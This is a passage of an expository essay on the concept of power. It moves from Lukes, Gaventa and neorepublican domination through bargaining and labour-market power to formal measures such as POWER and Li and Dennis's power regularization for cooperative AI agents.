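Bachrach and Baratz still wanted to see some sign of conflict, even if only a grievance voiced in private. They thought a researcher who found none had to presume that everybody really agreed. They added that perhaps only a philosopher could tell whether this agreement was genuine.

In a 1974 essay, reprinted in his 2005 book, Lukes argues that A can have power over B by getting B to do what B doesn't want to do, but also by shaping what B wants. He thinks shaping wants may be the most effective use of power, because it prevents conflict from arising. Control of information, the mass media and upbringing can all do this, without anything as extreme as *Brave New World*. Lukes finds good descriptions of this in *Who Governs?*, where Dahl observes that leaders shape people's preferences as well as respond to them.

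Lukes calls these the three *dimensions* of power. The prison guard can illustrate all three, if the prisoners would be better off with more time in the yard.

| Dimension | In the prison | What counts as the prisoners' interests |
|---|---|---|
| First: winning open disputes | The prisoners ask for a second hour in the yard and the guard refuses. | What they openly demand |
| Second: controlling the agenda | The guard runs the prisoners' meetings and never lets yard time come up. | Their demands, plus grievances that get no hearing |
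| Third: shaping wants | The prisoners have come to think that one hour is all that people like them deserve. | Also what they would want if they could choose freely |

In the last row, the prisoners ask for nothing, so the guard never has to refuse. His orders make less difference the more thoroughly he has shaped the prisoners' wants. Here their effect, measured by M, is zero, because the prisoners would go back inside after an hour whether or not he told them to.

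But M can detect this if we choose a different action. Suppose A's action is telling prisoners for years what they deserve, and B's response is being content with an hour. The difference between the two probabilities might then be large. Dahl's formula doesn't mention conflict, and Lukes points out that Dahl's definition doesn't require it, though Dahl's method in New Haven depended on open disagreement. The third dimension is hard to measure because we rarely know the second probability. We can't observe how the same prisoners would have responded if they hadn't been told this for years.

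### A quiet valley

In *Power and Powerlessness*, Gaventa (1982) applied these ideas to the Clear Fork Valley in central Appalachia, a region dominated by coal companies whose owners lived elsewhere. He looked for the "hidden faces of power", the forces that affect what people do and think without appearing in formal politics. The valley is a good test because people there so often failed to protest, and a researcher has to explain why.

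There are several possible reasons. Lukes reprints a list of them that the sociologist Charles Tilly drew up for people under domination in general. By that list, residents of a coal valley might get enough from the arrangement, such as wages, to put up with it. They might think they would lose too much by fighting. They might be resisting in ways that outsiders don't notice. Or they might be unaware of their own interests, perhaps because they have never come across another way of looking at their situation. Only the last reason is clearly Lukes's third dimension, and we can't tell which reasons apply by counting public decisions.

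Power over behaviour, agendas and wants can also occur together, and one kind can lead to another. Lukes argues that losing open conflicts and having issues kept off the agenda affect what people think. A miner who has seen every strike fail may at first be afraid to strike and later stop considering it.

James Scott, who studied slaves, serfs and others under harsh domination, thinks that most apparent consent is an act. People bow in public but mock their masters in private through jokes, songs and gossip. But he concedes that Gaventa's book supports the view that people can come to believe in the values that justify their position, or at least to see it as inevitable. Lukes replies that Scott took most of his evidence from places where the coercion was obvious, which is where we would least expect people to be deceived. He also thinks the same people could pretend to accept some things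 and sincerely accept others.

Gaventa's later work puts more weight on resistance. *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley – revisited* (Gaventa 2019) argues that commentators explaining Appalachia's support for Donald Trump had overlooked widespread resistance in the region, past and present. *Power and Just Transitions* (Gaventa and Schwartzman 2026) follows changes in the valley's power relations and community organising through coal's decline. Resistance is compatible with the third dimension of power, which Lukes says is never more than partly effective. But it makes the valley a less clear example of that dimension, and leaves open how much people stayed quiet because of their beliefs and how much because of fear or a lack of options.

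### Testing for things that didn't happen

The pluralists thought that this line of research was a mistake. Nelson Polsby pointed out that for every event there are infinitely many things that didn't happen, and asked which of them a researcher should study. He didn't object to studying outcomes that many residents wanted and didn't get, since Dahl's method had a reasonable chance of detecting those, but he objected to outsiders picking non-events that the residents didn't care about. Raymond Wolfinger added that if a theory predicts that people will rebel when left to themselves, and they don't, then either somebody's power held them back or the theory is wrong, and he saw no way to tell which.

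Lukes first answers that power may be at work even if nobody can show that it is, which is true but of little help to a researcher trying to find out. His second, better answer is that every claim about power, including all of Dahl's about New Haven, depends on a judgment about what B would otherwise have done. Open conflict makes this judgment easy because B says what he wants. Without open conflict, the researcher has to give reasons for thinking that B would have acted differently and identify the mechanism by which A prevented it.

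Crenson's study does fairly well on both counts. We can safely assume that people would rather not breathe poison, as long as cleaner air doesn't mean losing their jobs, and similar people in other cities acted against pollution. The mechanism was US Steel's reputation, together with its refusal to take a position.

The Indian caste system is a harder case, because an outsider might think that the lower castes simply accept different values. Lukes suggests looking at what people do when they have a chance to escape their position. Lower castes have often raised their standing by adopting the customs of the Brahmins, the highest caste, but one could object that in doing so they seem to accept the hierarchy. He finds it more telling that many Untouchables, the lowest group, converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which proclaimed equality and offered hope of escape.

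It isn't obvious how much this helps him, though. If people leave as soon as they can, perhaps they had wanted to leave all along, which would fit Scott's account at least as well. To support the third dimension in particular, we would need evidence that people's wants changed after the pressure lifted, which is harder to find than evidence that their behavior changed.

Lukes allows that A may exercise power over other people by doing nothing, or without knowing it. But he counts an effect on them as power only if A could have acted differently and, if A didn't know the consequences, could have found them out. He sets these conditions because he thinks the point of saying who has power is to say who is responsible. A drug company that sells a dangerous drug without checking it therefore exercises power over its customers, but cigarette companies did not exercise that power over smokers before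 anyone suspected that smoking was harmful.

### Who decides what someone's interests are?

The 1974 essay defines A as exercising power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. In the third dimension, these must be B's *real interests*, which B may not recognise. Polsby had already seen the danger that an analyst who assigns people their interests can dismiss anyone who disagrees as suffering from "false consciousness".

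Lukes answered in 1974 that B decides, by choosing under conditions of "relative autonomy", when he is free of A's power. A critic, Ted Benton, replied that an observer still has to judge when A's influence has faded enough, whether some third party has taken A's place, and why the choices B would make then should count for more than the ones he actually makes. And if B had had a completely different upbringing, he might hardly be the same person.

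In 2005 Lukes no longer thinks there is a single correct list of real interests. What counts as a real interest depends on what the researcher is trying to explain, and the researcher has to defend the choice. One option is to use what people need for almost any kind of life, such as health, food and shelter, whatever they say about these things.

A survey that Lukes takes from the economist Amartya Sen is the best evidence that we can't always rely on what people say. In 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Yet women were considerably worse off than men in health and nutrition. It would be strange to conclude that the widows had no interest in better health.

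But the survey doesn't show that anyone had power over the widows' beliefs. The philosopher Jon Elster argues that people lower their aspirations much as the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He thinks the mind does this on its own, and finds it implausible that rulers could bring it about on purpose. Lukes sees no reason why they couldn't, and adds that power doesn't have to be deliberate. He cites John Stuart Mill, who thought that men had turned "the whole force of education" to making women willing to submit.

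If power doesn't have to be deliberate, though, it is hard to separate from ordinary upbringing, which also shapes what people want. Lukes quotes the philosopher Charles Taylor, who remarks that people usually come to like the food they grew up with, and that it would be silly to call this domination by their culture. The widows' case is different because their attitude seems to have been bad for them. So the third dimension requires some view of what is good for people, and those who disagree about that will also disagree about where power lies. Lukes accepts this, and thinks it is true of every view of power, including Dahl's.

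### What Lukes changed in 2005

Lukes left the 1974 essay almost unchanged in the 2005 edition, but in the new chapters he says it was a mistake to define power by its exercise. He now says that power is a capacity, which someone may never use or need to use. Dahl had wavered on the same point. In his 1957 paper he writes in one place of what A "can get" B to do, and in another of a successful attempt. Lukes thinks that counting victories, as Dahl did in New Haven, can give evidence of power, but that neither victories nor resources should be confused with power itself. The United States, for example, had far more military force than its opponents in Vietnam but didn't have the power to win.

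Treating power as a capacity brings Lukes closer to Turner and colleagues, whose measure also concerns what an agent could do. But he thinks adding up a person's power requires value judgments. A judge who can impose the death penalty has more power than one who can only choose among many lesser sentences, because more is at stake for the defendants.

He also changed his mind about how *power over* relates to *power to*. In 1974 he criticised the sociologist Talcott Parsons and the philosopher Hannah Arendt for focusing their definitions on *power to*, because he thought this hid conflict between people. In 2005 he sided with those who treat *power over* as one kind of *power to*.

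Finally, Lukes no longer assumes that power over someone always works against that person's interests, which allows for cases like the basketball coach. He reserves the word *domination* for power that harms the interests of those under it and makes them less free to live by their own nature and judgment. Dahl clearly has power over Jones when he threatens to fail him. Lukes would call this domination only if it were bad for Jones, who may end up glad that he read the book. A neorepublican would ask instead whether anything stops Dahl from failing students at will.

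## Domination, dependence and economic power

If nothing stops Dahl from failing students at will, neorepublicans would say that he dominates Jones, however fairly he marks, just as a kindly master dominates the slaves he leaves alone. They also use the master's case to argue against defining freedom as the absence of interference, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains. On that definition, the kindly master's slaves have a good deal of freedom, and more than a brutal master's slaves. A slave who learned to read his master's moods, and so kept out of trouble, would become freer. Neorepublicans find this hard to believe because, although the slave's life may be getting better, his master can still do what he likes to him.

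In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit, the leading neorepublican philosopher, defines domination in terms of interference. Someone *interferes* with your choice if he removes one of the options, replaces it with another (for example by attaching a penalty), misleads you about it, or credibly threatens to do any of these things. He *dominates* you in that choice if he can interfere more or less at will. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire an employee for speaking out about the government, but lets her say what she likes at election time. Pettit says she has latitude but not liberty, because she speaks only with her employer's permission.

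The employee doesn't have to know about this power, and might discover it only years later. The employer does have to know, because Pettit thinks that someone unaware of his means of interfering isn't really able to interfere. (Turner and colleagues' second version of POWER is similar in counting only what an agent knows how to do.)

Pettit is mainly concerned with *basic liberties*, the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. By his test, people have enough protection in these choices if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

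### Dependence, imbalance and checks

Frank Lovett, another neorepublican, puts more weight on the victim's inability to leave. Lovett (2009), in *Domination and Distributive Justice*, describes domination as the arbitrary power that some people or groups wield over others who depend on them. Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, draws on both Pettit and Lovett to give four conditions:

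- The parties have a *social relationship*, in which what one does depends partly on what the other does.
- There is an *imbalance* of power, which allows one to interfere in the other's choices.
- The weaker party is *dependent*, which means that leaving would cost him unreasonably much, even if it is possible.
- The stronger party's power is *arbitrary*, because the weaker party can't check it.

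A café owner who may throw out customers on a whim has arbitrary power over who sits at his tables. But if there is another café next door, his customers don't depend on him, so on this account he doesn't dominate them. The only doctor on an island does dominate her patients if she can turn them away on a whim, because they depend on her for treatment.

Neorepublicans disagree about what makes power arbitrary. Lovett thinks power is not arbitrary if it is constrained by effective rules that everyone knows. Pettit thinks the people subject to the power must control it themselves. In his example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him not to return it without 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob can then frustrate her wishes for a whole evening, but he does so on her instructions. Prison rules that the prisoners had no say in might therefore meet Lovett's condition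 but not Pettit's.

The imbalance condition is also controversial. In *Does domination require unequal power?*, MacRae explains why it can seem to follow from the other conditions. If B can interfere with A as much as A can with B, B can keep A in check by threatening to retaliate. But the philosopher Andreas Schmidt imagines two equally fast gunslingers in a place without law. Whoever draws first can kill the other, so being evenly matched protects neither, and Schmidt concludes that they dominate each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, MacRae agrees that each is at the other's mercy but denies that this is domination, because he thinks the complaint against slavers and tyrants was always about unequal status.

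### Can a power that nobody uses take away freedom?

Liberal critics such as Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter, in *Social Power and Negative Freedom* (2007), think that an unused power reduces freedom only if there is some probability that its holder will use it. Carter starts from a strict definition, on which you are unfree to do something only if somebody else makes it impossible. This seems to imply that even threats leave people free, since you can still refuse to pay a bandit who demands your money or your life.

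Carter answers by counting combinations of actions. You can keep your money, and you can walk away unharmed, but the bandit will prevent you from doing both. He therefore reduces your overall freedom, which depends on all the combinations open to you, each discounted by the probability that someone would prevent it. Similarly, Pettit's employee can speak out, and she can keep her job, but if there is a 10% chance that her employer would fire her for speaking, doing both counts for nine-tenths as much as it would if he had no such power.

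Carter counts the combinations of actions open to a person, and this accounts for much of what neorepublicans object to. A slave who has to flatter his master to be left alone can't both speak his mind and be left alone, so he has lost a combination even if nobody touches him. Even the kindest master might lose his temper, or die and leave his slaves to a crueller heir, and Carter can count those risks too. But if the chance of interference were zero, Carter would say that the master's power took away no freedom.

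Neorepublicans reply that interference must be impossible, not just improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* gives the example of a generous husband in a society that lets husbands frustrate their wives' choices. His wife is subject to his power whether he wants it or not, and this may affect how other people treat her, for instance when she looks for a job.

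Taken literally, the reply implies that you are unfree to go to the shops because a stranger could stab you on the way, which can't be right. Pettit and others therefore said that freedom requires only that the stranger can't stab you *with impunity*. But if the police catch seven attackers in ten, it isn't clear whether the other three make everyone unfree. Gangs are also a problem, since almost anyone could be overpowered by some group of people if they got together.

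Pettit now distinguishes between interference that is possible *for* someone and the possibility *that* someone will become able to interfere. An employer can fire his employee today, whereas strangers who might one day unite against her can't do anything yet, because they aren't organised and don't know that the others would join in. She has reason to worry about both in proportion to how likely they are to harm her. But only the employer already has power over her, which gives her a further reason to object. Pettit thinks this reason remains however unlikely the employer is to use that power.

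The distinction deals fairly well with the gangs, but it helps less with the man who has a knife in his pocket now. Pettit accepts that protection never has to be absolute, and that social norms or the fear of disgrace may be enough to stop the rich from using some of their powers. But such norms seem to work largely by making interference unlikely, which is the critics' point. Lovett and Sean Ingham have suggested another test, which is whether anyone would behave differently after learning that a man is harmless. In a traditional patriarchal society, employers might treat a wife as more independent if they learned that her husband was kind. In San Francisco the news would make no difference, so Lovett and Ingham think we can ignore the possibility that he is a tyrant. Critics answer that we can ignore it only because it is so improbable.

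The two sides still recommend different remedies. A subject's score on Carter's measure rises if the master becomes kinder. Neorepublicans want to make him less of a master by curbing either his arbitrary power or his subjects' dependence on him. POWER is closer to Carter's measure here, because an MDP contains the probability of each result but not who could have changed it. If a master were certain never to interfere, his slave could have the same POWER as a free person.

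### Emerson's rule

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) set out a theory of dependence in *Power-Dependence Relations*, decades before Lovett. He objects to calling people powerful without saying over whom, because the same person may dominate one neighbour and defer to another. In his theory, power belongs to a relationship between two people or groups.

A's dependence on B has two parts. It increases with how much A wants the things that B can help him get, and decreases with how easily A can get them elsewhere, allowing for the cost of doing so. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. Emerson's rule connects the two:

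Power of A over B = dependence of B on A

An employer has less power over an employee who could easily get another job without a long commute, because that employee depends less on the employer. Similarly, a child who has only one possible playmate depends more on that playmate, who therefore has more power over the child. This power can extend well beyond the need that created it. For example, someone who depends on another person for love and respect may agree to commit a crime for them.

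Emerson offers the equation as a premise, not a measured result, and he does not specify exactly how wants and alternatives combine. It still helps show what would change a relationship. If the gatekeeper needs his employer more than the employer needs him, Emerson's theory allows four ways to make the relationship more equal. The gatekeeper can come to care less about the job, or find other people who would hire him. The employer can come to value the gatekeeper's services more, perhaps because the gatekeeper flatters him or gives him status. Or the gatekeeper can join with all the other gatekeepers in the area, so that the employer has nobody else to hire.

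Two people who depend on each other equally still have power over each other. Dependence may be equal both in a devoted couple and between two casual acquaintances, but each member of the couple can get the other to do far more than an acquaintance could.

Emerson also describes *cost reduction*, in which the weaker party adjusts his values until obedience no longer hurts, leaving the balance of power unchanged. He suspects that this partly explains submissiveness among people of low caste. It resembles the shaping of wants that interested Lukes, except that the stronger party needn't do anything beyond making demands.

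People can depend on a company without being dominated by it in Pettit's sense. A town with a single water company depends on it completely, but if the law fixes the price and forbids the company to cut anyone off, the company can't exploit that dependence at will.

### Purchasing power and market power

Economists use "power" in several senses, which involve different degrees of control over other people. *Purchasing power*, what a person's money can buy, is close to POWER. A richer person can usually buy everything a poorer one can and more, which is useful for a wide range of goals. If each affordable good were a state that the buyer could reach in one step and stay in, and rewards were uniformly random, being able to afford four goods instead of two would raise POWER from ⅔ to ⅘.

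Purchasing power still depends on other people. If someone tries to take a jacket without paying, the shopkeeper or the police will probably stop them. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls purchasing power a very reliable indicator of how far others will stop you from doing things. This doesn't mean that customers control the shopkeeper. By Emerson's rule, a customer has very little power over a shopkeeper with hundreds of other customers, but a great deal over one with no others.

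*Market power* is control over price. The usual measure of a seller's market power is the Lerner index, named after the economist Abba Lerner, which compares the price P with the marginal cost MC, the cost of producing one more unit:

L = (P − MC) / P

If a company charges 15 for a product with a marginal cost of 10, the index is 5/15, or ⅓. Under perfect competition it would be 0, because buyers would leave any seller who charged more than marginal cost. If the seller has chosen the most profitable price, the index also shows how easily buyers can do without the product. At ⅓, raising the price by 1% would reduce sales by about 3%, compared with about 10% at ⅒.

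This resembles Emerson's point about alternatives, but the index measures the price a seller actually charges, not what he could do. Suppose one company makes a life-saving drug and sells it at cost out of kindness. Its index is 0, although its patients depend on it entirely and it could raise the price tomorrow. The company is in much the same position as the kindly master. A perfume company might have an index of 0.9 even though its customers would hardly suffer without its perfume.

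Employers can have market power as buyers of labour. In *How Does Market Power Affect Wages*, Stelzner and Paul (2018) examine the gap between a worker's wage and the value of what an additional worker produces, which would not exist in a perfectly competitive market. They add that most economists long treated employers' market power as a special case, found in company towns like Pullman, Illinois.

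Naidu (2021), in *Varieties of Private Economic Power*, argues that market power gives employers scope for "arbitrary whim", because they can impose large costs on workers at little cost to themselves. Suppose each worker at a company produces 20 an hour, and each extra 1 in the hourly wage attracts another 100 workers. The most profitable wage is 10, which attracts 1,000 workers and gives a profit of 10,000 an hour. If the boss cuts the wage to 9.50 out of spite, 50 workers leave and profit falls to 9,975. The company loses 25 an hour, while the 950 workers who stay lose a total of 475. Small wage changes barely affect profit near the most profitable wage, so competition for profit does little to restrain the boss.

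### How a better offer elsewhere changes a bargain

*Bargaining power* is the ability to get good terms in a particular deal, and much of it comes from *outside options*, what each side would get without the deal. Suppose a fisherman and a boat owner can earn 100 a day together. If they don't work together, the fisherman would make 20 fishing from the shore and the owner could rent the boat out for 40.

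In the solution proposed by the mathematician John Nash, they choose the split that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. If x is the fisherman's share, he gains x − 20 and the owner gains 100 − x − 40. The product is:

(x − 20) × (60 − x)

This is largest when the fisherman gets 40, halfway between 20 and 60, and the owner gets 60. Each gets his outside option plus half of the extra 40 they make by working together.

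Then a cannery offers the fisherman a job worth 40 a day. Working together now adds only 20 to what they could get separately. Each gets half of that on top of his outside option, so they split the money 50–50. The table also shows what would happen if their options changed in other ways.

| Fisherman's outside option | Owner's outside option | Extra from the deal | Fisherman gets | Owner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
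| 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 |

The cannery's job offer costs the owner 10 a day even though the fisherman doesn't take it, nobody controls the owner, and he can still rent out his boat for 40. An agent can therefore get better terms from other people, at their expense, by keeping an option open, without using it or giving an order. Here the owner loses exactly what the fisherman gains because the total stays at 100, but the two amounts needn't be equal if the total can grow.

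Emerson's rule helps to explain the change. At the old split, each man would have lost 20 if the deal had fallen through. After the cannery's offer, the fisherman would lose nothing by leaving on those terms, while the owner would still lose 20, so the fisherman can demand more. At 50–50, each would lose 10, and they are evenly matched again. The owner ends up poorer but less dependent on the fisherman than before, so it would be odd to say that he has come under the fisherman's power.

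How much an unused option matters depends on the rules of the bargain. Nash's solution, as used here, takes the outside options to be what the two men get if they fail to agree. If instead they earn nothing while they haggle, and taking an outside option ends the talks for good, the fisherman's threat to leave for 40 isn't believable when he can get 50 by staying. In standard models of this kind, two equally patient bargainers split the money 50–50 with or without the cannery's offer. An offer of 60 would still help him, because he would take it rather than accept 50.

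### Why the gatekeeper doesn't dare refuse

In the simplest model of a labour market, everyone who wants to work at the going wage has a job. A gatekeeper who lost his job on Monday could start an identical one on Tuesday. He would lose nothing, so by Emerson's rule his employer would have no power over him.

The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis think real labour markets don't work like this, even when many employers compete. A contract can specify the gatekeeper's hours, but it can't easily specify how alert he must be in a way that a court could enforce. Employers therefore pay workers more than they could expect to get otherwise, and threaten to dismiss those who slack. When all employers do this, wages are too high for everyone to find work, and the resulting unemployment makes dismissal costly.

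As Palermo (2016) explains their view, power goes to the *short side* of a market, the side with fewer people, who can easily find someone else to deal with. When there is unemployment, employers are on the short side. Suppose the gatekeeper earns 120 a day, would get 50 a day in benefits, and would need 40 days to find a similar job. Dismissal would cost him 2,800, while his employer could replace him by the afternoon. If he could find a job in two days, dismissal would cost him only 140. A higher wage would make him better off, but it would also increase what he loses if he is dismissed.

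An employer's power over a worker differs from market power because it doesn't require a shortage of competitors. In a textbook chapter, Bowles models a perfectly competitive labour market that still leaves people unemployed and in which the employer exercises power over the worker. The cause is the incomplete contract, not an outside force that keeps wages from falling. In *Contested Exchange*, Bowles and Gintis complain that liberal writers worry about the political structure of the state but not that of the economy, and they partly blame an outdated version of microeconomics.

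Other economists see employment as purely voluntary exchange. In 1972, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued that an employer has no more authority over an employee than a customer has over his grocer. The customer tells the grocer what to hand over, and can "fire" him by shopping elsewhere. The employee can also quit at any time. On this view, employment is a series of agreements that either side can end, and an order is just a proposal about what to exchange next. Palermo calls the position provocative and ultraliberal.

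The comparison is good if both sides can easily replace each other. But two sides can be equally free to leave even though one would lose much more if they parted. The grocer loses little when one customer leaves, whereas the gatekeeper would lose 2,800. A grocer with only one customer would be in a similar position to the gatekeeper. Agreement doesn't rule out power either, since the bandit's victim also agrees to hand over his money.

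A defender of Alchian and Demsetz could answer that the bandit makes his victim worse off, while the employer offers something the worker prefers to unemployment. That moral difference is important, but it doesn't settle whether the employer has power. Carter cites the philosopher Hillel Steiner's argument that offers and threats work the same way, by changing which action a person prefers. He adds that an offer of $10,000 not to park somewhere will usually change a driver's behaviour more than the threat of a $10 fine.

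Quitting also frees a worker from only one particular employer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nineteenth-century labour republicans complained that workers without land or tools had to accept some boss, even if they could choose which one. That choice still helps, because it makes each boss less able to abuse his position.

Whether an employer with this kind of power dominates his workers depends on how he is allowed to use it. A law against firing people for their political opinions wouldn't make losing her job any less harmful to Pettit's employee, but her employer could no longer freely use the threat of dismissal to keep her quiet.

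## Where ability and control come apart

A man who employs a gatekeeper can get his gate opened by controlling somebody else. On one view, his power over the gatekeeper is just one of his abilities, like being able to chop wood. Amy Allen holds this view, as has Lukes since 2005. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg treat power over people and the ability to achieve goals as separate ideas.

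### One concept or two?

The etymology of "power" supports the ability sense. Pitkin points out that the word is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean "to be able". Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as his "present means" of getting "some future apparent Good". His definition includes means that give control over other people, such as the guard's keys, and means that don't, such as the hermit's axe.

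The philosopher Peter Morriss defends the ability view. He separates *ability* from *ableness*, which also requires the right circumstances. A strong swimmer in a desert has the ability to swim, but not the ableness, because there is no water. POWER is closer to ableness, since the hermit's POWER is lower at the lake than in the clearing, even though he has the same arms and legs in both places. Morriss also thinks power over other people is awkward to add up. If you have enough money for one car, you can buy B's or C's but not both, and it isn't obvious how much power that gives you over B.

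Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues that attributions of "power to" also refer to social relations, so the two phrases describe two aspects of one concept, social power. The hermit's example makes this view attractive. In a crowded country, he could plant an orchard only if the law kept other people off his forty acres, so his power to plant would depend on a power to make trespassers leave.

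Morriss replies that people's dependence on each other is a fact about the world and doesn't change what the word "power" means. Pansardi answers that a relational reading best fits how social and political theorists use the word. Morriss seems right about the concept, because a hermit can build a boat without having power over anyone. But for people who live among others, Pansardi's point means that describing what someone can do usually involves saying a good deal about what others must do or put up with.

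Power over other people may well be a kind of power to achieve goals, but a measure of the power to achieve goals won't necessarily detect it. A single number for everything an employer can do, including making a gatekeeper get up at five, wouldn't show whether any of those abilities involved another person.

### Getting what you want without trying

People also confuse power with success. The political philosopher Brian Barry separated them with three definitions, which *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) sets out before criticising how others used them. *Luck* is the probability of getting what you want without trying. *Decisiveness* is how much trying adds to that probability, so it closely resembles Dahl's M. *Power* depends on how much opposition you could overcome, so you have more of it if you would still be decisive when many others wanted something else.

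Suppose a town council does what Ann wants 80% of the time if she stays at home, and 85% of the time if she turns up and argues. For Bob, the figures are 30% and 60%. Ann gets her way more often, but Bob makes six times as much difference by turning up. In an example from Lukes and Haglund, Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, which makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica, but not for that reason more powerful.

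POWER includes a lot of luck. With uniform random rewards, someone in a dead end scores 0.5 without being able to choose anything. Someone with nine options scores 0.9, where a blind pick would give 0.5 and choosing adds 0.4. Adding 10 to every reward raises everybody's POWER by 10, though nobody can do anything new. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, requires a measure of power to track steering rather than luck, and rejects POWER partly for this reason. Comparing two states, as Turner and colleagues do, removes the luck in simple cases like these because it is the same in both states, but it doesn't remove it in general. For example, a passenger locked in a train to somewhere nearly everyone loves would have high POWER.

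POWER varies the agent's own goals and keeps everyone else's behaviour fixed, while Barry keeps the agent's goal fixed and varies what everyone else wants. If the kindly master went further and granted his slave's every wish, the slave would have high POWER, because he would get whatever he happened to want. Barry would call him merely lucky, because he would get nothing from a master with other preferences.

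In *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, Basteck and Lojkine (2025) study rules for collective decisions under which nobody gains by lying about what they want. They assume that any of the outcomes that matter to you could turn out to be your favourite. They prove that one rule then leaves you at least as well off as another, for every combination of people's preferences, only if it always gives you at least as wide a choice. You can therefore do well without power while other people happen to agree with you, but you can't rely on doing well whatever they want.

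### Are capitalists powerful or lucky?

The political scientist Keith Dowding built a theory of power on this distinction. He separates *outcome power* ("power to"), the ability to bring about outcomes, from *social power*, the ability to do so by deliberately changing other people's incentives. He also thinks some groups are *systematically lucky*, meaning that the structure of society gives them what they want without their having to act. In an interview with New Philosopher, he said that people may call someone powerful for getting a lot of things when that person has very few resources and is just lucky. Resources needn't be money. In his example, a bullied child's stubbornness is a resource, because never giving way may eventually make the bully stop.

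By this account, much of capitalists' apparent power is luck. Governments need investment and have elections to win, so they avoid policies that would hurt business, without business having to do anything. Dowding explains Gary's delay in acting on air pollution the same way. Everyone would have gained from cleaner air, but each resident had little reason to do the work of organising, and US Steel benefited. He also thinks East Chicago acted earlier partly because it happened to have an unusually able person in the city attorney's office. He uses the term "blame fallacy" for looking for a culprit whenever people are powerless.

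Lukes and Haglund accept that showing power is at work takes evidence rather than suspicion. But they think "systematic luck" doesn't explain why the same groups keep winning, because luck means chance or fate. They also reject the requirement that social power be deliberate. Investors who move their money may put people they have never heard of out of work, and it would be odd to say the investors lacked the power to do this just because they hadn't thought about it. Their best evidence is the comparison with Scandinavia, which shows that capitalist countries differ a great deal in income distribution and welfare. How much capitalists get therefore depends on political choices as well as on the logic of capitalism.

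Dowding and Barry had already debated this in one issue of a philosophy journal. In *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck*, Dowding (2003) argued that his definitions produce fewer anomalies than Barry's and are more useful for empirical research. In *Capitalists Rule. OK?*, Barry (2003) replied that capitalists collectively do have power over governments, and that people can deny this only by limiting the concept of power arbitrarily.

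Dowding offers a test that could settle many of these cases. If the group could respond when somebody challenged its interests, it has power as well as luck. A company that could move abroad passes the test, even if no minister has ever dared to raise its taxes. The further requirement that the company act deliberately seems less useful, because other taxpayers are equally badly off whether or not it does. Under that requirement, the company gets its low tax rate by luck if ministers already know it would leave, and by power if it has to tell them.

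### Putting control into a formula

The concepts used to define POWER can also describe control over others. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, used them this way to prevent one faulty agent from ruining a team's work. They imagine AI agents that can either work separately or form an assembly line. The line produces more, but it stops if any agent on it fails.

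They use a *Markov game*, which is an MDP with several agents, each of whom chooses actions and collects rewards of its own. For a state s, and given everyone's current policies, the power of agent j over agent i is:

power(i, j) = [r + E U(s′)] − min over a of [rₐ + E U(s′ₐ)]

The first bracket is what i can expect if j follows its usual policy, which is the reward r now plus i's expected return U from the next state s′. In the second bracket, j takes the action *a* that is worst for i, then returns to its usual policy after that one step. The difference is how much i would lose. This measure is based on the worst that someone else could do to i, given i's actual goal, whereas POWER averages the best that an agent could do for itself over different goals.

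The Attack-Defense game lasts one step, in which each player picks X, Y or Z. The table shows your payoffs, and the other player's are the same with the roles swapped.

| You play | Your payoff if the other plays X | If the other plays Y | If the other plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best joint result is for both to play X and get 3 each. But either player could then switch to Z and leave the other with nothing, so each has a power of 3 over the other. If you play Y, you get 2 instead of 3, but you get it whatever the other player does, so her power over you falls to 0.

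Li and Dennis penalize each agent by λ for every unit of power that others have over it. X is then worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so Y is better when λ is above ⅓. They prove that the penalty has the same effect as a certain probability of attack. If the other player turns hostile with probability λ, X also has an expected payoff of 3 − 3λ.

They also give a larger game in which protection comes in stages. The last column follows from the payoffs.

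| Your action | If the other cooperates | If she attacks | Her power over you | Best when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | −2 | 5 | below 0.2 |
| B | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.4 to 0.67 |
| D | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 to 1 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 0 | above 1 |

Each step down the table lowers a player's payoff by half a point and reduces the other player's power over her by less than the previous step did. Complete safety is therefore worthwhile only if she gives more weight to that power than to her own payoff.

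In a cooperative computer game modelled on *Overcooked*, agents trained with the penalty had less power over one another than agents trained only on the task. The penalty applies in every state. If it applied only at the start, agents would stop guarding against each other as soon as one misbehaved, and would go back to the assembly line when they had most reason to avoid it.

If every action open to j harms i by exactly 10, j's power over i is 0, because the two brackets are equal. For example, a man who will give you his cold whatever he does doesn't have power over you. This result looks odd at first, but Li and Dennis accept it because the harm is inevitable. It also fits Lukes's condition that someone has power over another only if he could have acted differently.

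### What the formula misses

Li and Dennis say they aren't looking for the most general definition of power, and theirs leaves out some kinds of control.

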